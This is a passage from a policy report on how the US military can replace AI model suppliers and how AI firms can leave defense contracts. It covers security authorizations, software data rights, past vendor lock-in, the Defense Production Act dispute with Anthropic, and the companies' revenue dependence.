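The substitute then needs an authorization to operate, in which a senior official, called the authorizing official, accepts the security risk of running the system. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the steps. The program team decides how sensitive the system's information is and selects security requirements to match, usually several hundred from a federal catalog of more than 1,000. The contractor puts them in place and gathers evidence that they work. An assessor checks the evidence, and the authorizing official decides whether to approve the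 system. The approval can last up to three years, and someone is supposed to monitor the system throughout.

An authorization covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology used for a particular mission, so a command can't assume it may use a program just because another command does. It can ask its own authorizing official to accept the earlier assessment, but officials want different paperwork and have little reason to rely on each other's judgment. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials. A system that handles raw intelligence may need a second authorization from the intelligence community.

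Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no reliable benchmark for how long this takes on average. One cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 of its projects found timelines of up to 36 months, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to online portals. Newcomers seem to lose most of their time before the technical work begins, in finding an official with the right authority and learning what that official wants. At least one program at the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, found officials with backlogs of more than a year.

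These delays favor the existing supplier whatever the quality of its product. The supplier already has authorization, and Carroll notes that officials tend to prioritize established programs with stable funding and familiar staff.

A newcomer can save time by running its software on a platform the government has already approved. Software designed for such a platform may automatically meet more than 80 percent of the security requirements. The military services own some of these platforms, and companies own others, such as Palantir's Foundry. An agency can therefore replace a model within Palantir's software more easily than it can bring in a whole new system, but this arrangement also makes the agency more dependent on Palantir.

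The Pentagon accepts much of the criticism. CDAO's *Operation Vulcan Logic*, which describes the office's own faster route, calls the usual process "often opaque, compliance-focused, resource-intensive, and time-consuming." Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, says an overhaul is under way to replace periodic reviews with continuous monitoring, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. The process has already been through more than a decade of reforms, so caution is warranted. Carroll finds that nearly every claim of a very fast authorization involves a program that already had the right tools and contacts, which a replacement supplier may lack.

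### Moving the data and rebuilding around it

The command's raw drone footage should be easy to move if the government owns it and stores it in a common format. The analysts' corrections, saved searches and records of past results that have built up around the footage are harder to move, because Larkfield may store them in a format that only its program reads.

An agency can also lose ownership of its data. At one of the six civilian agencies in GAO's 2024 review, a contractor moved the agency's data into a vendor's cloud and, when the contract ended, required the agency to pay to regain ownership.

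Replacing an AI system can also require reprocessing the documents it searches. Many systems help a language model search documents by converting each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model that produces these lists determines what the numbers mean, so a different model can't use the existing lists. A team that switches models can keep its documents but has to convert them all again.

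Prompts also need revising. An instruction that one model follows reliably may make another too brief or too cautious, or lead it to return a table when the next program needs a list. Fixing one prompt may take minutes, but a large office can have thousands, many written by people who have since moved to other posts.

Agents are harder to rebuild. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a series of steps, often using other software, and an error in one step can spoil later ones. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and the old model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the agent finishes 82 percent of its tasks without a mistake. A new model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time would look almost as good in a test of single questions, but the agent would finish only 67 percent of its tasks without a mistake.

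Replacing a model is much easier if the prime contractor built the system so that every request to the model passes through one small piece of connecting software. The team can then change that piece and leave most of the system alone. If the prime wrote calls to one supplier's model throughout the code, programmers have to find and rewrite each one.

### Testing the new system and retraining its users

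Before the command relies on the new program, it needs to know whether the program is at least as good as the old one, and a small test can't establish that. If Larkfield's program misses 4 percent of vehicles and the rival's misses 6 percent, a test on 100 vehicles would find about four misses and six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the team would need to test each program on about 1,900 vehicles. At five minutes per vehicle, a cleared analyst would need about four weeks to label them correctly.

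The command can reuse the labeled footage to test later programs if it owns the labels and keeps them out of the suppliers' training data. So the first replacement may cost more to test than the second.

Users also have to learn the new program's faults. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she worries that this risk could rise slightly early in a change of models. Users who know which of the old model's answers need a second look may keep checking for its mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The magazine expects the change to be hardest on the heaviest users, who have customized their workflows the most.

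An agency can reduce this danger by running both products side by side for a while and comparing their results, but then it pays for both and needs the old supplier's cooperation.

### Who may change the software

An agency may want to keep the old product and have someone else maintain it. Whether it can depends on its rights in the software. The main defense rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's addition to the FAR. Under DFARS's *252.227-7014 Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), rights in software that is not a commercial product depend mainly on who paid to develop it.

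| Who paid for development | What the government receives | Can a rival take over the software? |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Yes, for any purpose |
| The government and the company | Government purpose rights, normally for five years, then unlimited rights | Yes, for government work |
| The company alone | Restricted rights | Only for limited tasks, such as correcting faults |
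| Any source, if the software is a commercial product | The rights in the seller's license | Only if the license allows it |

Under restricted rights, the government may run the program on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it for its own use. It may let a service contractor correct faults, connect the program to other software or respond to an urgent tactical situation, but it can't give the code to a competitor to build the next version.

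All three kinds of standard rights are irrevocable, so after the contract ends the government can keep using noncommercial software it has received. A subscription to a hosted commercial model normally gives no such right.

Frontier models are commercial products, so the government starts in the weakest position. DFARS's *227.7202-3 Rights in commercial computer software or commercial computer software documentation* limits it to the rights in the license unless it negotiates for more. Under DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026), officials may not require a seller to give up further rights in commercial software. They can require a record of changes made to the software at government expense. That record might help a successor understand what Larkfield did for the command, but it would not give any right to the underlying program.

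Under the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on AI programs, officials should plan for more than that. The 15-page guidance refers to retraining a model nine times, by Trope's count. An agency that intends to retrain a model or move it to another system is supposed to plan how to secure rights to the training data, the documentation and the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Trope's main criticism is that the guidance doesn't specify who will control the retraining. A developer may refuse to let the customer do it, because retraining can change what the model does and prepare it for uses the developer has prohibited.

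Officials have few ways to get what this guidance asks for. They can offer money or favor bidders that grant more rights, but a developer with many commercial customers can decline. A newer Pentagon manual on contractors' technical data covers other transaction agreements as well as ordinary contracts, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*.

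A legal right is also useless without the material it covers. If Larkfield never delivered its source code, unlimited rights would not help a rival maintain the program. Officials told GAO that the office that manages the Navy's F/A-18 fighter rejected 80 percent of the data deliveries it received because the contractor had put the wrong restrictions on them (*Weapon System Sustainment*, 2025). The Defense Department's inspector general reported that the Air Force could not be reasonably sure it had obtained the rights it meant to buy, according to MeriTalk.

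### Lock-in before AI

For decades, the military has had to return to the same suppliers because it lacks the rights it would need to use others. GAO studied five weapon programs and found that all five depended on particular companies for maintenance. The F/A-18 program tried for more than ten years to buy the rights to a set of radio-frequency cables. Only the original manufacturer can make them, so maintainers take them from grounded aircraft. On a Littoral Combat Ship, a small Navy warship, a repair contractor would not replace a broken crane motor unless the manufacturer was present. Arranging that took two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

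The Army repeatedly failed to obtain unlimited rights to the data for its basic Stryker combat vehicle, so in 2024 it gave the prime contractor a five-year technical support contract, worth about $534 million, without competition. When it bought a new gun system for the Stryker a few years earlier, it gave bidders credit for offering more data rights and obtained a complete set of technical data. The Army had competing bidders for the gun but only one possible supplier for the vehicle.

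GAO picked programs with known data problems, so its five-out-of-five result can't be generalized to the whole military. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programs is better evidence of how common the problem is. Half reported that gaps in data or rights had hindered competition or the military's own maintenance. The programs indicated that most of their justifications for contracts without competition were based on inadequate data, software or license rights. Nearly half said suppliers' proposed prices for the missing material were not fair and reasonable. Program officials may have an incentive to blame suppliers for high costs, but the survey matches GAO's detailed findings.

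Having the drawings or source code gives an incumbent an advantage that a new competition can't remove. An agency may invite anyone to bid, but a rival without that material can't promise to do the work.

Software licenses can have a similar effect. Five of the six civilian agencies in GAO's 2024 review had run into license terms that made it harder or more expensive to use cloud computing. Vendors made three of them buy the same licenses again for use in the cloud. Vendors also required or encouraged three agencies to run software on the vendor's own cloud.

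The evidence from the Pentagon is more mixed. In GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force all described restrictive terms, but four of six technology projects reported no effect. Officials thought this might be because those four had set up their software in the cloud from the start rather than moving it there from older systems. If so, the difficulty may come more from old systems than from the cloud.

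#### The review of SpaceX

The clearest recent test outside AI came in June 2025, when President Trump fell out with Elon Musk and suggested ending the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Musk threatened to decommission SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, which carries astronauts and cargo to the International Space Station, but soon backed down. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the acting national security adviser for contingency plans and warned that suddenly ending the contracts could leave gaps that endangered national security (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Amid Trump-Musk Fight, Warren Presses Rubio on National Security Contingency Plans*, 2025).

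On June 9 an official at the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for a scorecard on each SpaceX contract, listing its value and any viable competitors, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to defense and to NASA's missions, although some remained under scrutiny. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) gives the same account and points to the company's dominance in rocket launches and satellite internet.

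Both articles rely on the Journal's unnamed sources, and neither the scorecards nor the reasoning behind each decision is public. The account is still plausible because the president had publicly attacked the company's owner and officials would have had a strong incentive to find contracts to cut. The scorecards reportedly included information about competitors, which suggests the main obstacle to cutting contracts was the lack of a replacement. The government could have ended ordinary procurement contracts with a notice and a settlement, but it would still have needed another way to reach orbit.

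### What is different about AI models

SpaceX now sells the Pentagon both rockets and, since it absorbed xAI, a general-purpose AI model. The rockets are much harder to replace, because a new one takes years to develop and certify and few companies can build one. Several companies offer general-purpose models that answer plain-language questions through similar interfaces. An agency that uses a model only to summarize reports may be able to switch suppliers by changing a setting, testing the result and adjusting a few prompts.

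A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones." Palantir benefits commercially if that is true, since its customers keep its software when they change models. But the claim fits how this kind of software works, and by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude. The source was describing only how models are swapped, which is a small part of replacing a product. Kahn told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months."

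A model becomes much harder to replace when an agency tunes it on classified data. Tuning adjusts the model's weights using examples of the work the agency wants done. Those adjustments fit only that model, so a new supplier's model has to be tuned separately. The agency can do this in a secure computing center if it has kept the examples and a good test, and if it has time and the new developer's consent, but if the old supplier prepared the examples and kept them, the agency has to start again with new ones.

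Developers often keep their models as what Trope calls a "black box" that customers can't access directly. A customer that buys a model as a service may never receive the tuned weights, even though the tuning used the customer's own classified examples.

Agents can tie an agency to a supplier even if the agency hasn't tuned the supplier's model. If a command builds 50 agents that depend on how one model uses other software, it has to test each of them again after switching models. The Pentagon's January 2026 memo set up projects to develop agents for battle planning and office work, so a model that would have been easy to replace as a chatbot may become hard to replace within a few years.

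In the same memo, the Department of War tried to limit this by telling managers buying AI to insist on modular systems, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect to them without the prime contractor's help. That should reduce the programming work, but it can't make two models behave alike.

#### Frequent upgrades

AI models also change much faster than weapons or most software. The memo calls for the newest models to reach users within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. An agency that follows this policy will have to retest its prompts and agents several times a year even if it never changes suppliers.

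The security process is poorly suited to this pace. An authorization describes a system as it was on one day. A significant change may require another review, but Carroll notes that nobody has precisely defined "significant." A program manager can install an update and hope the authorizing official agrees it was minor, or hold it back for months. The memo created a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. This may shorten the wait, but federal law still requires agencies to protect their information systems.

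Agencies might meet the 30-day target by testing too little. Hegseth wrote in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". A team following that instruction might accept a new model after a test too small to reveal that it misses 50% more vehicles than the old one.

Frequent upgrades make leaving cheaper relative to staying, because only the extra work of changing suppliers counts as a switching cost. In the earlier example, the command would spend $1.5 million on replacing Larkfield. If $600,000 of that went on retesting and retraining that Larkfield's own next version would require anyway, the extra cost of leaving would be $900,000. Over five years, Larkfield could then charge only 18 percent more than its rival, instead of 30 percent, before the command would save money by switching.

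The saving will usually be smaller than this for a frontier model, because a new version from the same developer tends to keep the same interface and behave more like the old one than a competitor's model would. It may also stay within the existing authorization. But an agency with a good test, an up-to-date list of uses and staff who are used to changing models has done part of the work of leaving its developer before any dispute begins.

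## How a technology firm can leave a defense contract

Under the standard FAR clauses, only the government may terminate a federal contract for convenience. A company that stops work without the government's consent risks a termination for default and could have to pay for a replacement contractor.

### What keeps a contractor at work

A dispute with the agency doesn't suspend the contractor's duties. The Disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved. Sellers of commercial products have the same duty under their own standard clause, according to the legal news site Mondaq. If a contractor refuses to follow the contracting officer's directions during the dispute, the boards that hear contract disputes generally treat the refusal as abandoning the contract, according to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed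 with Performance*.

The basic clause requires a contractor to keep working only during disputes over claims "arising under" the contract. These are claims that can be resolved under another clause, such as a request for more money after the agency changes the work. A claim that the government broke the contract often can't be resolved under any clause, so it only "relates to" the contract. Under the regulation's section *33.213 Obligation to continue performance*, agencies can use an alternate clause that requires the contractor to keep working during both kinds of dispute. The contracting officer must then consider helping to finance the work. A contractor with the basic clause can argue that a serious breach by the government frees it to stop. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would remove that argument by extending the basic clause to both kinds of claim, according to Hogan Lovells'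 *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026).

Other clauses let the government keep a contractor past the date when it hoped to leave. Not every contract contains them all.

- FAR 52.217-9 lets the government take up option periods. It must normally give 60 days' preliminary notice, which does not commit it to extending, under the text in SamSearch's *Option to Extend the Term of the Contract*. For services, the base and option periods together normally can't exceed five years, according to SamSearch.
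- *52.217-8 Option to Extend Services* (1999) lets the government require up to six more months of services at the contract's existing rates, which can rise only if the Labor Department revises prevailing wages.
- *52.237-3 Continuity of Services* (1991) requires the contractor to train its successor and, if the government asks, to provide handover services for up to 90 days after the contract expires. The government pays for this.
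- A defense rule covers services that a mission can't do without. Bidders must plan to keep working through a crisis for up to 30 days or until normal operations resume, according to CustomsMobile's *252.237-7024 Notice of Continuation of Essential Contractor Services*.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented drone-footage firm, signs a contract with one base year and four option years, and regrets it after three months. The military command could end the contract that day, or it could keep Larkfield working for another five and a half years by using all four options, then the six-month extension, then the 90-day handover.

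Contracts that work by individual orders also commit the company more than the agency. The agency has to buy only the guaranteed minimum, but the company generally has to fill any order up to the maximum, which can be far higher.

### Declining, expiring and negotiating

A contractor has the most freedom before it signs. It can decline to bid, refuse a new agreement, or turn down a change that falls outside the scope of an existing one. It can also leave when the last option period ends. Sometimes it can leave earlier, because the government must exercise an option exactly as the contract provides, and the contractor can refuse the extension if the notice comes late.

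Between those dates, the company needs the government's consent to leave. An agency may well agree if it has another supplier, since an unwilling contractor is unlikely to do its best work, but it has little reason to agree if it can't replace the product easily.

#### Google and Project Maven

Google left Project Maven, its best-known military project, by letting its contract expire. It had agreed in September 2017 to supply AI tools for the project, which analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a government technology company, so its agreement was not with the Pentagon.

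In April 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon drone project, because "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Greene presented this as the natural end of an 18-month contract and said there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Backs Away From Controversial Military Drone Project*.

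Google kept working for another nine months on a project it had publicly disowned. It did not break any promise to the customer, and the customer had time to find another supplier.

The break was also less complete than it sounded. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts. Google's new AI principles, published a week after Greene's announcement, renounced weapons but allowed other work for the armed forces. In an email the following March, Google's senior vice president Kent Walker repeated the pledge not to renew but appeared to hedge on cutting all ties with Maven, according to The Intercept (2019). The company taking over the work would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

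Maven continued after Google left and grew into the Palantir system that later ran Claude. Google also pursued other defense work. It won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022, dropped its pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, and signed a prototype agreement that July. In 2026 it agreed to supply the classified networks. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote that employees opposing the new deal appeared to have limited leverage.

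Google's exit from Project Maven was about as easy as such exits get, because the contract was short, the technology was at an early stage, and other companies wanted the work. It is therefore weak evidence that a developer could leave as smoothly once commanders rely on its model every day.

#### Microsoft, Anduril and the Army's headset

A company can also leave by handing the contract to another firm. Federal law generally forbids a contractor to transfer a contract on its own, but the government may accept a successor through a novation, an agreement that puts the new company in the old one's place. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the successor normally has to acquire all the assets used to perform the contract. The original contractor guarantees the successor's performance, so it may still be responsible for the work after it leaves.

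The largest recent transfer involved the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), augmented-reality goggles that show soldiers maps, targets and night vision. In 2018 Microsoft won a prototype agreement worth about $480 million and based the goggles on HoloLens, its commercial headset. Employees petitioned the company in February 2019 to drop the project. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused, saying that the company would not withhold technology from democratically elected governments. In March 2021 the Army awarded Microsoft a production agreement worth up to about $22 billion over ten years.

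When soldiers tested the goggles in 2022, they reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress refused most of the money the Army had requested to buy more, and the Army had Microsoft redesign them. In October 2024 Microsoft stopped making the HoloLens 2, the commercial headset the goggles were based on, while still maintaining the military version.

On February 11, 2025, Microsoft and Anduril, a defense technology company, announced that Anduril would take over production, further development and delivery of the goggles if the Pentagon approved. The Army approved the transfer that spring. Anduril was a natural successor because it had already been fitting its software into the goggles and its founder, Palmer Luckey, had started the virtual-reality company Oculus.

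All three parties had a reason to agree. Microsoft could give up hardware it no longer wanted to make, Anduril gained a large program, and the Army could continue its project without starting again. Microsoft stayed involved as Anduril's preferred cloud supplier for the work. The Army did not commit to Anduril for the long term, and later in 2025 it gave prototype awards for a successor system to both Anduril and a start-up called Rivet.

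The IVAS agreement lay outside the FAR, so the parties could negotiate the transfer without the standard novation form, but they still needed the government's approval. An AI developer would find this route harder. Anduril could take over drawings, code and a production line, but another company could take over Claude only if Anthropic handed over the model. Transferring a contract for a frontier model would therefore usually mean replacing the product.

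### Leaving because the government broke the terms

OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government violated the terms, and that it doesn't expect this to happen. Even if the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to keep working during a dispute, the company would have trouble exercising that right.

A firm would first have to follow the procedure in its contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, pointed out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that OpenAI has not disclosed the notice, cure and dispute provisions of its agreement with the military. A cure provision gives a party that breaches a contract time to fix the breach. If OpenAI's allowed 30 days, the military could use the model in a way the contract forbids for a month, then stop, and OpenAI would have no grounds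 to terminate.

OpenAI would also have to learn of the violation. Its cleared engineers and the classifiers that monitor use give it a better chance of doing so than most suppliers have. But an engineer who saw a forbidden classified use could not describe it to executives or outside lawyers who lacked clearance or a need to know. The people deciding whether to terminate the contract might have only a colleague's word that something was wrong.

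The firm and the government may then disagree over whether the use was a violation. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, as first announced, did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). Days later, the two parties added wording that forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The added text also says that the system shall not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) warned that the word "intentionally" may leave room for information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of a broader task.

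Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, read the new wording as a hostile government lawyer would. In comments that thezvi reproduced, he identified the word "surveillance" as the weak point, because the foreign intelligence law cited in the contract defines it narrowly. A government lawyer could argue that searching purchased location records is only data analysis. The words "tracking" and "monitoring" are harder to get around, but the lawyer could argue that a single search is neither. Carson still thought the new text was an improvement if both sides acted in good faith.

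A court might never settle the question. In the dispute over the A-12 aircraft, the Supreme Court left both sides where they stood because the evidence was secret. If a court applied that rule here, a developer that had already stopped work might escape damages, while one that had kept working and sued might recover nothing. The military worries about this because it gives the developer some reason to leave the contract before arguing its case.

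Even when a firm succeeds in terminating a contract, it does so after the use it objected to. Tillipman therefore thinks OpenAI's technical controls may be its most meaningful protection, since a classifier can block a request before the use occurs. That seems right, but the Pentagon may not accept the block. The published terms allow all lawful purposes, while OpenAI claims full discretion over its controls, and outsiders don't know which provision prevails. Remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggest the company is relying more on goodwill than on a contractual right. He told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

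Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. The most obvious such power is probably the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between the powers in the DPA's first title, which work quite differently from one another.

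The priority power lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract before any other. This part of the law is well established, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. If the government applied it to an AI developer, the military's requests to a model would get computing power before other customers' requests.

The president's other powers are broader. He can require a capable company to accept and perform a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. It has seldom used that power since, although the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

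The government's power to compel a company to accept a contract matters most for a company trying to leave. Letting a contract expire is the cleanest way out, but a developer could wait until the government's options to extend the contract run out, finish its handover, owe the Pentagon nothing, and still receive an order to sign a new contract.

#### The threat to Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act if the company did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. They also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk. When Anthropic refused, the administration declared it a supply-chain risk and apparently dropped the other threat, as Lawfare noted. As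 a result, no court has ruled on whether the act can stop an AI developer from leaving a defense contract.

The answer would depend on what the government demanded. Faster access to Claude on Anthropic's usual terms would raise few legal problems. The government was more likely to demand Claude without the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It could argue that this is the same product, with the same weights, sold on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could argue that the limits are part of what it sells, so Claude without them is a product it doesn't offer to anyone.

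That distinction matters because the statute doesn't clearly let the government demand a product a company doesn't make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, think it grants that power. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's court of appeals, argues that Congress should have granted such a power explicitly. Courts have also become more skeptical when an agency claims vast power based on vague wording, and the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

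The regulations also let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale. Both exceptions apply "unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise", in Rozenshtein's paraphrase, so they protect a company much better from an overreaching procurement office than from a determined president.

Rozenshtein cites another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thought neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly toward the government on this demand because the allocation language is so broad. But an expert named Dodge said in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that nobody had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or to force it to make a product it considered unsafe. Such a use could still be legal, but a judge would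 have no precedent and would have to rely on the text alone.

The government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could respond that the act defines services to include developing critical technology. Anthropic could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, but they relied on a different statute that gave the FBI less legal support. Retraining also raises a First Amendment question, because the courts have not settled whether a developer's choices in training a model are protected expression.

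A company that received such an order would risk criminal penalties if it disobeyed while disputing the order. Bullock expected that Anthropic would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Baker observed that officials can sometimes get what they want without issuing an order, merely because they might have the power to do so.

The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the administration was still using it to pay for energy projects in late October. This suggests the act is still in force, though the power to spend money under it is separate from the power to compel a company to sell.

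### Whether a firm should be free to leave

The military argues that an operation can't pause while a supplier reconsiders. A company that can withdraw a tool in the middle of a campaign has some influence over that campaign, even if it never uses that power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Lawfare's analysis found serious legal faults in the designation but accepted that, from the government's perspective, Claude raised real concerns about the vendor's reliability.

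Jerry McGinn, who studies the defense industry at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raised a practical objection. He told the broadcaster that contractors don't usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products, because the two sides would then have to negotiate use cases in every contract. Tillipman maintains that contractors restrict the government's use all the time. Both can be right, because limits on copying or modifying a program are routine, while limits on which military operations it may support are much less common.

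The firm's case is that selling one thing to the government doesn't oblige a company to sell everything the government might want. The Center for American Progress described the dispute as one over whether an American company can set terms for its own products. Anthropic also said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger American troops, which should interest a commander. A supplier that can't refuse has less reason to give such a warning. Tillipman expects companies that fear punishment to accept whatever terms the government proposes, including bad ones.

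Critics also saw a contradiction in threatening to ban Anthropic as a danger while compelling it to sell because the government needed its product. The government could answer that it needed Claude now but wanted to stop using it within months. That position is coherent, but it would justify compelling the company to sell only during a transition.

The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on a transition than they sounded. Hegseth wanted Anthropic's services for up to six months, and according to thezvi, the company was willing to accept termination and help with the wind-down. Under the FAR's continuity clauses, a contractor similarly stays for a fixed time and then leaves. This arrangement fails when the company objects to a current military use of its technology, because a six-month handover could mean six more months of that use. A developer that runs its own controls could block that use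 and keep supporting other uses, but the Pentagon would probably call that a veto too.

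## Revenue dependence and bargaining power

A company can refuse the Pentagon's terms more easily if it earns most of its money elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million. By that summer the company was taking in about that much every 26 hours. But a quarrel with the government may also drive away other customers.

### How to measure dependence

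Revenue, which a company records as it delivers the work, differs from both a contract's ceiling and the money obligated under it. If Anthropic earned the $2 million obligated at signing evenly over its two-year prototype agreement, it would record about $1 million of revenue a year, or 0.5% of the $200 million ceiling. Any sales through Palantir or Amazon would add to this.

The direct share of a company's revenue comes from US defense customers, including sales through prime contractors. The exposed share comes from every customer who might leave if the government barred the company. Besides defense customers, these can include civilian agencies, contractors' private business, and banks that prefer to avoid a supplier in trouble with the government.

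Suppose Larkfield, the invented drone-footage firm, earns $5 million a year. The military command pays $2 million of that and the prime contractor $1 million, so the direct share is 60 percent. A border agency pays another $1 million and might also drop Larkfield if the Pentagon bans it, so the exposed share is 80 percent. If there is an even chance that the border agency leaves, a ban would cost Larkfield an expected 70 percent or so of its revenue.

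### Anthropic's two shares

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly revenue from the amended filing. Multiplying each quarter's revenue by four gives a rough annual figure to compare with the ceiling.

| Quarter | Revenue | Yearly pace | $200 million as a share of the yearly pace |
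|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.5 billion | 3.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | 1.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | 0.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | 0.3% |

The agreement did not change, but its ceiling went from a noticeable sum for Anthropic at signing in July 2025 to a trivial one fifteen months later. These percentages overstate the agreement's importance because they treat a two-year maximum as one year's income.

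They leave out Anthropic's other defense and intelligence work, however, and the reported figures don't show how much that work brings in. Even if all its defense work came to $1 billion a year, five times the ceiling, the direct share would be only 1.5 percent.

Anthropic's way of counting revenue lowers the share slightly. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, including the cloud company's cut. If half of sales went this way and the cloud companies kept a fifth of the price, Anthropic's revenue after their cut would be 10 percent lower, and the ceiling would be 0.33 percent of annualized revenue instead of 0.29 percent.

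The exposed share is much harder to estimate because it depends on how customers read the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the narrowest reading in a company statement, writing that the supply-chain risk designation covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On that reading, the exposed share is hardly larger than the direct share. President Trump added the civilian agencies by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

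Under the widest reading, which was Hegseth's, defense contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, about $8 billion, came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). All three companies work for the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with computing, so a ban taken literally would have cut off those sales and made it hard for Anthropic to serve its other customers.

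That was never likely, and some customers could have switched to buying from Anthropic directly. But much smaller losses would still have hurt. According to Fried, the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, which works out to an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them would have cost Anthropic about eight times the Pentagon ceiling.

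Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 percent of those customers' total expenses in the third quarter. A manufacturer with a large federal contract might well give up Claude to protect that contract.

### Palantir and Lockheed Martin

Palantir, which supplies the Maven system, had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025. About $1.9 billion, or 41 percent, came from the US government. That figure includes civilian agencies, so the defense share is somewhat lower. Including foreign governments, the government share was about 54 percent.

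Lockheed Martin, the largest traditional defense contractor, reported sales of $71.0 billion for 2024. The US government accounted for 73 percent of those sales, including 65 percent from the Defense Department. Sales abroad made up 26 percent, and American commercial and other customers 1 percent. Foreign weapons sales need US government approval, so the government could put almost all of the company's revenue at risk if it chose to.

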